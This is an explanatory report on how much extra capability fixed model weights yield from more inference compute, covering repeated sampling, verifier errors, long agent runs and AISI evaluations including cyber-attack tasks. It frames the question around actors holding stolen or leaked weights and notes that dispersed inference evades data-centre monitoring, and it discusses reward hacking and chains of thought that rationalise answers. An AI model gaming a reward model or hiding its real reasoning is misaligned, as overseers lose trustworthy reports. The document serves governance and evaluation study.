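# How much inference compute it takes to get more capability from a fixed AI model

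## What inference compute can buy when the weights are fixed

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Developers set the weights through training, and anyone with a copy can then run the model. Running a trained model is called inference. Inference-time scaling means using more computation on each task during inference, without changing the weights, to get better results.

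Models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. To produce one token, the hardware runs the text so far through the weights, which yields a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the process, so a thousand-word answer takes about 1,300 rounds. For a given model, twice as many tokens take roughly twice as much computation, and somewhat more when the text is very long.

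In training, the model also predicts the next token, but in existing text, and the training program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens, dividing the work among many thousands of accelerators (chips built for AI workloads, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs). All of those chips adjust one shared set of weights, so they have to exchange corrections at every step, and one slow link can hold up the whole run. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, therefore calls for a single large cluster with a very fast internal network, although some developers have split a run across several data centres connected by fast private links.

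One copy of a large model usually runs on several accelerators, which need fast connections to each other. But copies working on different tasks don't need to exchange data during inference, so one can run in Norway and another in Texas. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) points out that an operator can therefore spread inference over many locations, and that governments will find it harder to keep track of new frontier models by watching the largest data centres.

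Analysts often count AI chips in H100-equivalents, named after a 2022 Nvidia chip. A chip with twice the H100's computing speed counts as two. This makes it easy to total different kinds of chips, but the unit is based only on speed, and a chip's memory can matter just as much for inference.

OpenAI made inference-time scaling a main route to capability in September 2024 with o1, a model trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that o1's accuracy rose steadily with the time it spent thinking. Other developers followed, including DeepSeek with its R1 model. The practice is now standard enough that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to account for inference compute, as Ord notes.

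This matters a good deal to an actor that has the weights of a frontier model but no cluster that could train one. The actor may have stolen the weights, obtained them through a leak, or downloaded an open release. Edwards and Emberson, in a May 2026 entry of Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, put open models four months behind the best closed ones. The actor may still own or rent a smaller number of accelerators. How much more capability can it get by using more compute on each task and running more copies of the model?

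### Inference at deployment and inference inside training

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), Ord distinguishes inference-at-deployment from inference-during-training, two ways a developer can use extra inference. At deployment, the extra computation goes into the current request and leaves the weights unchanged. During training, the developer runs a model at length to produce unusually good outputs, then trains a model on them. If this works, the new weights give answers of similar quality without the extra computation.

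AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, used inference compute both during training and at deployment, and Ord uses it to explain how the training part works. Its network could propose a move immediately or guide a search that called the network thousands of times. Search made the program play better with the same weights. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves chosen by the search, used the improved network in new searches, and repeated the cycle over 29 million games. The finished program had an estimated Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. A 400-point lead on this scale means odds of roughly ten to one, and the best human players were rated in the low 3,000s. Search during training therefore helped the network improve from random play to professional strength even when it played without search, and search at deployment added about 2,100 points with the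 weights fixed.

Go is a favourable case because its rules determine who has won, and nobody should expect gains of that size from a language model on open-ended work. Drawing on a 2023 analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson at the research institute Epoch AI, Ord estimates that using ten times more inference compute on a task can improve a language model's performance roughly as much as three to ten times more pre-training compute, with gains often levelling off after a few orders of magnitude. The analysis predates o1, and gains may level off at a different point in newer models. Still, a model with fixed weights has a range of capability, and how much the operator spends on inference determines where in that range it performs.

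For an actor who uses the weights as they are, only inference compute at deployment matters. This restriction is a little artificial, because fine-tuning an existing model takes a small fraction of the hardware of a frontier training run, and an actor with a modest cluster could do some of it. In that respect, estimates that leave out fine-tuning are a lower bound on what the actor could achieve.

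### Better answers and more workers

Extra accelerators can be used to spend more computation on each task, which gives better answers, or to run more tasks at once, which gets more work done. People often confuse the two because both can involve many copies of a model running in parallel. But 64 copies attempting the same question together produce only one answer, while using as much hardware as 64 copies working on separate tasks.

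OpenAI's results for o1 show how much extra compute better answers can require. The company tested the model on the 2024 AIME, a 15-question mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 11.1 questions on average with a single attempt at each. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts per question raised the score to 12.5, and ranking 1,000 attempts per question with a learned scoring function raised it to 13.9. Generating a thousand times as much text therefore added 2.8 correct answers. If OpenAI had instead used those 15,000 attempts on 15,000 different questions of equal difficulty, o1 would have answered about 11,100 of them correctly.

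Whether to use extra compute on one hard task or on more workers depends on the work. If a whole project is waiting on one proof or one obscure bug, successes on other tasks don't help, and using a thousand times more compute on that problem may be worthwhile. If the work consists of many moderately hard jobs, as much of engineering does, more workers accomplish far more. An operator can also mix the two. Ord observes that one can use 1,000 times more inference compute on a hard mathematics problem than on a simple one, whereas a model improved by ten times more pre-training costs more to run on every task. He expects extra inference to help most on tasks whose answers can be checked objectively and on tasks that take people a long time.

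With a fixed stock of chips, using more inference per task means serving fewer tasks. In Ord's example, each task takes 100 times more inference, so the same chips can serve only 1% as many. This factor of 100 is the inference multiplier, which is how many times more serving capacity a method uses per task than one ordinary run of the same model. At that multiplier, hardware that could run 30,000 ordinary agents runs 300. Ord adds that the loss can equally be treated as one of speed, with as many copies as before each working at a hundredth of the pace and the same total work finished per day. Anyone running the model needs this much inference compute even if they got the weights for free, so Ord thinks that heavy reliance on inference somewhat lowers the value of stealing them.

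For a fleet of workers, the hardware requirement depends on three quantities:

- the tokens that a unit of work takes, where the unit might be an hour of one agent's labour; a method with a high inference multiplier usually raises this number;
- the hardware that each token takes, which depends on the size of the model, on the chip, and on how many sessions share the same loaded weights;
- the units of work in progress at the same time.

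Multiplying these quantities, in matching units, gives the number of accelerators, so a tenfold error in any one of them puts the result off by the same factor.

### Research-automating scale

An agent is a model running in a loop with tools. It writes code, runs it, reads the output and chooses a next step, and can continue for minutes or days. The number of concurrent agents is the number of these loops running at the same time. Research-automating scale means enough concurrent agents to do a substantial part of a frontier laboratory's research.

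That work includes more than programming. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI sorted its researchers' use of agents by a taxonomy from Epoch AI, which covers deciding what to work on, design, building, running experiments, analysis and communicating the findings. Use grew in every category between January and August 2026, though high-level planning remained a minimal share of what the agents wrote. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A fleet of agents can therefore do a substantial part of the research but still need people to choose its direction and correct its mistakes.

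Nobody knows how many agents the definition requires. Three reference fleets cover the plausible range: 1,000 agents, 30,000 and 1,000,000.

A moderate-sized research organisation already uses about a thousand agents. As of mid-August 2026, OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. A thousand agents running round the clock supply 3,000 such workdays a day, which is the agent labour that about 970 researchers would use at OpenAI's ratio.

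The middle fleet comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Shirin Ghaffary's September 2026 Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported that over 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at the company at any one time. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* puts the number at about 30,000 and links it to Anthropic's most-used internal platform, so the company's total may be higher.

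This figure seems high compared with OpenAI's. At OpenAI's ratio of agents to research staff, 30,000 agents working without a break would correspond to a staff of about 29,000, far more than either company has. Anthropic may rely on agents more heavily, but the two companies are probably also counting different things, since a session waiting for an experiment to finish may or may not count as an agent at work. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring covered more than 1 billion agent decisions in August. If those 30,000 agents made all of them, each made about 45 decisions an hour, or one every 80 seconds, which is slow enough that they could have spent much of their time waiting. Estimating hardware use from the number of agents therefore also requires knowing the rate at which they use tokens.

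Mint reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning that it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. It is not fully autonomous in any of the areas measured. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the effect on progress. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI.

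Outsiders cannot fully check that attribution. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even if the attribution is correct, the doubling came from agents that worked alongside Anthropic's researchers and used its hardware for experiments, and a copy of the weights includes neither. The middle fleet is thus a fair match for "a substantial part" of a laboratory's work, but an actor running 30,000 agents on its own should not expect the same acceleration.

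The fleet of a million agents is the low end of an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2024 that the chips used to train a frontier model could afterwards run "millions" of copies of it. Ord treats this number as a key parameter for AI governance because it affects how large a new model's impact is on the day it is ready. A frontier laboratory could reach a million agents by switching its training cluster to inference once the training run had finished. An actor without such a cluster would have to assemble comparable capacity from other sources, though it could spread that capacity across many sites.

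## Repeated sampling and best-of-n selection

The simplest way to use more inference on a task is to run the model on it many times and keep the best answer. Because the software picks each token partly at random, two runs on the same prompt usually give different answers. Best-of-n sampling exploits this in three steps:

1. Run the model n times on the same problem, keeping the runs separate.
2. Score each answer with a verifier, which may be a test suite, a proof checker or another model.
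3. Return the answer with the highest score and discard the rest.

Generating n answers takes about n times the inference compute of one ordinary run, because each answer requires roughly as much text, though runs that share a prompt can share some of the computation. Best-of-n fails if none of the answers is right, or if the verifier picks a wrong answer over a right one. Drawing more samples increases the chance that at least one is right, but it also adds wrong answers that the verifier has to reject.

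### Coverage

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one of the drawn answers is right. For a single problem it is a probability, and it depends on p, the chance that one attempt succeeds. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each attempt is independent and has a probability p of 1% of being right. A hundred attempts then have about a 63% chance of producing at least one right answer, since all of them fail with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Raising that chance to 99% takes 459 attempts. The number needed is nearly proportional to 1/p, so a 99% chance takes 44 attempts when p is 10% and about 4,600 when p is 0.1%.

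In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one sample, on mathematics and programming tasks with up to 10,000 samples per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real GitHub issues where each attempt is a whole session of browsing and editing code, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system then available solved 43% with one attempt. Sampling a cheap model repeatedly could also save money. Five DeepSeek attempts per issue solved 29.6% for a total of $10.80, while single attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the same tools solved 26.7% for $51.

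These DeepSeek figures count an issue as solved if any attempt passed the benchmark's tests. A programmer with a new bug rarely has tests that can be used to identify the right fix, so 56% is what the model could reach with ideal selection. The benchmark's tests also gave inconsistent results on the same code for 11.3% of the issues, but Brown and colleagues found similar results when they excluded those issues.

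Repeated sampling doesn't help when p is zero or close to it. The Pythia models, a family of small research models, solved none of the competitive programming problems with 10,000 attempts per problem, perhaps because their training data contained less code. A stronger model has a higher p, so it needs fewer samples. Brown and colleagues found that, within a model family, a weaker model needed a roughly constant multiple of the stronger model's samples to reach the same coverage. At equal compute, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 covered more problems than the 70-billion-parameter version on three sets of mathematics problems, but the larger model nearly always covered more in competitive programming.

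### Why average coverage rises slowly

If every SWE-bench Lite issue had the same 15.9% chance of success, the formula would predict 58% coverage after five attempts. DeepSeek's model needed 250 attempts to reach 56%. The formula holds for each issue separately, but the issues vary widely in difficulty, and the average depends more and more on the hardest ones as attempts increase.

An imaginary benchmark with four equally large groups of problems shows the effect.

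| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Average coverage | 19% | 43% | 68% | 91% |

Coverage in each row rises quickly once the number of attempts approaches 1/p. But each tenfold increase in attempts brings only one more group to that point, so average coverage rises by about 25 points each time.

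Brown and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of average coverage often falls as a power law, a/kᵇ, where k is the number of attempts and a and b are constants for a given model and benchmark. When coverage is high, this quantity is nearly equal to the share of problems still unsolved. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the power law appears when the density of problems with single-attempt success rate p is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹ near p = 0, and, under mild conditions, only then. For example, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, b is 1 and the unsolved share after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1). A smaller b means more very hard problems. Halving the unsolved share takes twice as many samples when b is 1, four times as many when b is 0.5 and about ten times as many when b is 0.3.

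This held for Pythia models' answers to 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. The failure rate fell exponentially on each problem, while the average followed the power law. The same theory can be used to forecast coverage with less compute, by estimating how success rates are distributed from a modest number of samples and then calculating the rest of the curve. On synthetic data, this method recovered b with about a tenth of the error of ordinary curve fitting.

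### o3 on ARC-AGI-1

In December 2024, OpenAI had a preview version of its o3 model tested on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that on 100 non-public puzzles, the model scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. Tokens per puzzle rose from 335,000 to 57 million. At $80 per million tokens, the cost per puzzle rose from about $26 to $4,560, compared with the roughly $5 per puzzle that ARC Prize had paid people. The larger run cost about $453,000 more and solved about 12 more puzzles, or about $38,000 per additional puzzle.

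The result shows that raising the inference multiplier from about 6 to about 1,000 can still improve a model's score, at least on short problems with definite answers. ARC Prize could only speculate about how o3 worked, so it's unclear how much of the remaining 12.5% was lost because o3 never produced the right answer and how much because it produced the right answer but didn't select it. OpenAI had also trained this version on 75% of the benchmark's public training set. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model that used less compute per task. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) reports that it scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium.

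### Choosing among the answers

With an exact checker, every problem that has a correct sample can be solved, so success keeps rising for as long as coverage does. Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, has a checker that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. If such a checker sometimes rejects a correct answer, for example because it runs out of time, the operator can draw more samples. Very few kinds of work have an exact checker.

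Majority voting needs no checker, because it returns the most common answer. *DynScaling* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one of the most robust methods that work without a separate verifier. But once voting has identified the model's most common answer, more samples don't improve the result. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote over many samples will almost always choose the wrong one. Voting also needs answers that are easy to match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, which makes it hard to use for programs, since two correct programs may share almost no lines.

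A learned reward model, which is trained to score answers, can in principle pick out a rare right answer that voting would miss. In practice, the gains from drawing more samples have often stopped early. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 answers to each of 128 MATH problems from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer among the samples, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The best accuracy from voting, a reward model or a combination of the two rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. At 10,000 samples, even the best method missed an available right answer on more than half of the problems.

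This plateau partly reflects a weak reward model from 2024. With o1, OpenAI solved more problems by using a scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts than by voting among 64. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions that had reached the right answer to grade-school problems and found valid reasoning in over 90%, even on problems the model seldom solved, so there was usually valid reasoning for a better verifier to detect. Some verifiers score each step of a solution as well as the finished answer, which also makes search possible.

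### Wrong answers that pass

Test suites are stricter than most reward models but less reliable than proof checkers. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are right, and that a test suite passes every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it accepts 100 right ones and 495 wrong ones, so only about 17% of the accepted answers are right. A larger n makes it more likely that at least one answer will pass, but doesn't change the chance that an accepted answer is right.

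*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that if an operator draws answers until one passes, the average number of draws is one divided by the acceptance rate. In this example that is 17 draws, compared with 100 for a perfect verifier. The faulty verifier seems to save compute, but five times out of six it accepts a wrong answer.

Selection works only if the verifier's false-positive rate is well below p, the share of samples that are correct. If p is 1%, the verifier can pass only about one wrong answer in 900 for 90% of the accepted answers to be right. With a 5% false-positive rate, only 17% of them would be right. Adding a second check with the same rate would raise that to 80% if the two checks made independent mistakes. Their mistakes often overlap, because a bug that appears only on unusual inputs can get past any test suite that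 leaves those inputs out.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured how often faulty programs pass tests on short Python exercises. They accepted programs that passed the exercises' original tests, then graded them with a much larger hidden set. One exercise asked for a program that returns the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program turned decimals into whole numbers, but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Weaker models wrote more faulty programs that passed. For several of these models, even the programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of samples could have matched its accuracy.

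Stroebl and colleagues then gave each accepted right answer a value of 1 and each accepted wrong answer a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even when computation was free. This is because a model solves the easy exercises in its first few attempts, and further attempts go to the hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. With a small penalty, the best number was much higher for some models. The exact numbers are specific to older models and test suites with too few tests, but any verifier that passes some wrong answers limits the accuracy that repeated sampling can reach.

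Mathematics has a similar problem when a grader checks only the final answer. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a gap between automatic and manual grading at every number of samples tested, and more false positives on harder benchmarks.

### Over-optimisation against a reward model

A reward model's score reflects the quality of the answer plus some error. Best-of-n selects the answer with the highest score, so it favours both good answers and ones the reward model overrates. With more samples, the largest overestimate becomes larger. Accuracy can therefore rise at first and then fall, even as the winning score keeps increasing. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

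Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain when accuracy falls as more samples are drawn. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring right answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one, so the result depends on the upper tails of the two score distributions. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest of m draws lies roughly √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the average. The group of answers with the higher average therefore tends to win when there are few samples, but the group with the wider spread tends to win when there are many.

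If right answers have a higher average score and at least as wide a spread, accuracy keeps improving. If they have a higher average but a narrower spread, it improves and then declines. The decline begins at around

n* = exp(d² / 2s²)

where d is the gap between the two average scores and s is how much larger the standard deviation of the wrong answers' scores is. With s at 0.5, a gap of 1 puts the turning point at about 7 samples, a gap of 1.5 at 90 and a gap of 2 at 3,000. A moderately better reward model can thus make hundreds of times more samples useful. The formula is only a rough guide, as it leaves out how rare right answers are.

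Even when accuracy keeps improving with more samples, it improves more slowly with an imperfect reward model than with an exact checker. If selection is perfect, the chance of failing a given problem falls exponentially with n, the number of samples. Yano and colleagues found that when an imperfect reward model's scores follow a bell curve, this chance falls only about as fast as a power of n.

They tested the account with six reward models on Brown and colleagues' collection of 10,000 answers per problem, which covers 2,878 problem-model pairs. Right answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, and this combination makes accuracy rise and then fall as samples are added. The team also devised a stopping rule that needs no answer key. After at least 32 samples, it fits two bell curves to the scores and stops sampling if they imply that accuracy has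 peaked. With the reward model that was easiest to over-optimise, the rule beat ordinary best-of-n on the problems where accuracy declined, and used fewer samples. It did not improve accuracy where more samples kept helping. All of this concerns problems with definite right answers, so it may not carry over to judgements such as which research idea is the most promising.

### How many samples are worth drawing

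An operator can estimate the gain from a pilot. Zhang and Li (2027), in *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics*, a paper for a 2027 conference, drew 64 answers to each of 200 problems per domain from models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They predicted the gain from four statistics:

- how much the level of agreement between answers varies from problem to problem;
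- how scattered the answers to a typical problem are;
- how much the answers vary in length;
- how early the first right answer appears.

The predicted ranking of 56 model set-ups had a correlation of 0.90 with the ranking by measured gain, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the method needs problems with known answers. An earlier version with 18 statistics had a correlation near zero for gains from majority voting, and a negative correlation when the researchers used mathematics alone to predict gains in programming. A pilot should therefore use the same kind of work as the fleet will do.

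The operator can vary n by question. Wang and colleagues draw a few answers to every question, then draw more for questions on which those answers disagree. This saves compute on questions where the answers agree, but it also stops sampling early on questions that the model consistently gets wrong.

With an exact checker, the operator can stop at the first right answer, so n becomes an upper limit and easy problems take few attempts. In the imaginary benchmark above, an operator with a limit of 10 makes about 50 attempts for each problem solved. Raising the limit to 100 takes about 240 attempts for each additional problem solved, and raising it to 1,000 takes about 1,400.

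About 10 samples is a sensible limit for ordinary work with imperfect tests, and fewer are better if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than accepting a right one does good. About 100 can be worthwhile when the tests are strict and the model succeeds roughly once in a hundred attempts. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, results from voting and reward models also stopped improving at around 100 samples.

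Drawing a thousand samples makes sense only when the checker is nearly exact and solving the problem is worth a thousand ordinary runs, as with a formal proof that a whole project depends on. With a thousand samples per problem, hardware that can run 30,000 ordinary agents could handle only 30 such problems at a time.

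## Long chains of thought and long agent runs

In best-of-n sampling, each attempt starts from scratch, so the model can't use the mistakes in one attempt to improve the next. An operator can instead spend the extra tokens on a single longer attempt, in which the model builds on what it has already written.

A chain of thought is the text a model writes before its answer. It helps because the model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the question is. If a problem needs more steps than fit into one token's computation, the model has to write down intermediate results, which it can then use in every later step. For example, to multiply 47 × 36, it can write that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, then add the two to get 1,692.

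The model can also check its work by calculating the product a second way. If the results differ, it can return to the last step that seems sound and try another route, which researchers call backtracking. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Ord compared this to giving an employee 100 minutes to write a report instead of 10, which leaves time to draft, criticise and revise.

A long chain of thought doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* that a chain may justify the answer after the fact or leave out the factors that produced it.

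### A skill that comes with the weights

Developers teach models to reason at length largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes it more likely to produce the kinds of chains of thought that led to right answers.

Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) estimates how much of the resulting improvement depends on longer chains. It compares Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which Ord assumes was its starting point. On the hardest MATH problems, Sonnet 3.7 scored up to 34 points higher, but with chains of equal length it would have gained only about 6 points. The other 28 points, or 82% of the gain, came from chains up to 30 times as long. On two other benchmarks, longer chains accounted for 63% and 92% of the gain.

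These shares come from one pair of models and depend on how one draws the trend line. Two Epoch AI researchers, Anson Ho and Arden Berg, had earlier attributed about half of the improvement to longer reasoning. Their baseline was the reasoning model with its thinking switched off. Even then, it wrote about twice as much as the older model, and Ord's lower estimate for training alone adjusts for this.

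Someone with a copy of a model's weights gets its trained ability to use long chains of thought, but can't extend that ability without further training. Li and colleagues note that a model can also learn from training examples how to split up problems, how to use tools and when to stop. Raising the token limit may therefore do little for a model that has learned to stop early or that repeats itself once it stops producing new ideas.

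### Agent runs and compaction

An agent extends the chain of thought over many turns of reasoning and tool use. After each turn, the software adds the tool's output to the text the model reads. A failed test or an error message gives the model information it could not have produced by reasoning alone.

After enough turns, the run's text no longer fits in the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. Context compaction makes room by replacing the older turns with a summary that the model writes. The run can then continue well past the size of the window, and the KV cache takes up less memory. But a summary can omit a detail that matters later, and the agent then has to find it again.

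The most detailed evidence on such runs comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its paper *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026) measured how scores change with the token budget, the maximum number of tokens a model may use on one task. The researchers' software compacted the context whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. They counted the tokens the model read as well as those it wrote. Since an agent sends its context back to the model at every turn, the same passage can count dozens of times.

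### What larger budgets add

McFadyen and colleagues ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They added earlier AISI results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks, though only Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were tested on all seven. In the main experiment, each model made ten runs at every task and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right. In the others, it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. A run ended early if another model flagged the agent as repeating itself.

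The table compares scores at the highest budget that published evaluations typically use with scores at AISI's limit. The last column shows each gain divided by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Type of work | Typical budget (tokens) | AISI's limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
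| Humanity's Last Exam | Academic questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench 2.0 | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench Hard | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores rose by just 1.3 points, but the budget rose by only about a third. Scores were still climbing quickly at the limit, although the narrow range makes that rate a rough estimate. SWE-Bench Pro scores had almost levelled off by 16 million tokens. Smaller budgets would have lowered both scores further. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 post about this work, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%.

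The FrontierMath result is the least certain because AISI used only 12 problems, so the average gain of 11.7 points equals between one and two problems. The gain also varied widely between models on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam.

A task counted as solved if any submission was right, even when the model couldn't identify which one. McFadyen and colleagues also rescored the runs without feedback, counting only the first or only the last submission, and solve rates fell on most benchmarks. An operator who can't recognise a right answer should therefore expect worse results than the table shows.

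AISI's cybersecurity suite has 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent has to exploit a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. AISI reports that models solved around 8% of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks needed up to 50 million. All ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token limit.

AISI also tested models on a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* had found no plateau on such long tasks, but in the later data, the progress of Anthropic's Mythos Preview levelled off after it had completed most of the steps. Sonnet 4.5's progress levelled off too, probably because it wasn't able to complete any more steps.

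On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may have lacked the medical knowledge, or that the way they were run or graded may have hidden further gains. Writing for longer can't help a model recall a fact it never learned, but an agent working on code or an exploit can try something, see whether it works and use the result.

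### Newer models make better use of large budgets

Newer models usually scored higher at AISI's limits, and on some benchmarks their scores also rose faster as the budget grew. On the capture-the-flag tasks, ranking the models by release date gave almost the same order as ranking them by how much each tenfold increase in budget helped (a rank correlation of 0.94). The correlation was 0.60 on FrontierMath and TerminalBench and much weaker on the other three benchmarks measured. Most of the improvement came from solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. Newer models also needed fewer tokens on four of six benchmarks, but these reductions were less consistent.

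AISI measures the effect of a larger token budget on cyber tasks using an 80% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened this horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

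The value of a copied model therefore depends a good deal on its generation. An actor with older weights can use more inference compute and still fall short of a newer model's performance, because the older model may stop improving first. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier than most of their successors.

### How a logarithmic axis hides the cost

Researchers usually plot these gains on a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase in tokens has the same width. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a post from March 2026, reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. Plotted this way, the results form a roughly straight line, although each doubling takes twice as many additional tokens as the one before.

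Suppose each doubling of tokens adds 5 points. Going from 1 million to 2 million tokens then takes 1 million extra tokens, while going from 32 million to 64 million takes 32 million extra tokens for the same gain. If tokens were plotted on a linear axis, the curve would flatten sharply.

In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025), Ord points out that brute force typically needs exponentially more compute for steady gains. On a logarithmic axis, Brown and colleagues' results from repeated sampling look much like OpenAI's chart for o1, so a straight line doesn't show that a model reasons efficiently. Ord guesses that o1 does better than brute force, but OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis. He would count a steeper line or a higher plateau as substantial progress, whereas a shift to the left only means that the compute needed for a given score has fallen by a constant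 factor. By this standard, the newer models AISI tested made substantial progress in cybersecurity, on FrontierMath and on TerminalBench.

Ord concludes more broadly that much of the recent progress in AI depends on inference that users have to pay for again on every task. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning works largely by making longer outputs useful, but replies that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. It also questions Ord's estimate that matching the effect of 100 times more inference takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, because he read it off a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis.

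A different reply concerns the size of the tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that a model may use more tokens simply because it is doing a bigger job. An eight-hour task also costs more than a one-hour task when a person does it. On this view, only a rise in the AI's cost relative to the human's should count as inference scaling. The post illustrates the distinction with invented data, but a second post from Redwood Research uses measurements and finds that this ratio has not increased across successive frontier models. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task that models could complete doubled about every three months. Ord had found moderate evidence for the opposite trend in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*

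Redwood Research's measurements weaken the claim that rising inference costs explain most recent progress between models. They don't contradict Ord's point about the cost curve for a single model, which is the curve that matters to anyone working with fixed weights. Redwood expects a model's token use to grow roughly in line with task length at first, and much faster as tasks approach the limit of what the model can do. It suggests that near that limit, in domains where answers are easy to check, eight times as much compute might double the length of task a model can handle. At that rate, AISI's twentyfold increase in budget would have made the time horizon 2.7 times as long. The actual increase was about sevenfold, so the best models still seem to have been well short of the steepest part of the cost curve on cyber tasks.

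### When longer runs stop helping

The best length for a single chain can be short. McFadyen and colleagues limited reasoning to 16,000 tokens per call to the model, where accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks. But scores on that benchmark kept rising well beyond 64,000 tokens per run, because the models could submit new answers. Resubmission added 25 points when models received feedback on whether their answers were correct, and 9 points when they didn't.

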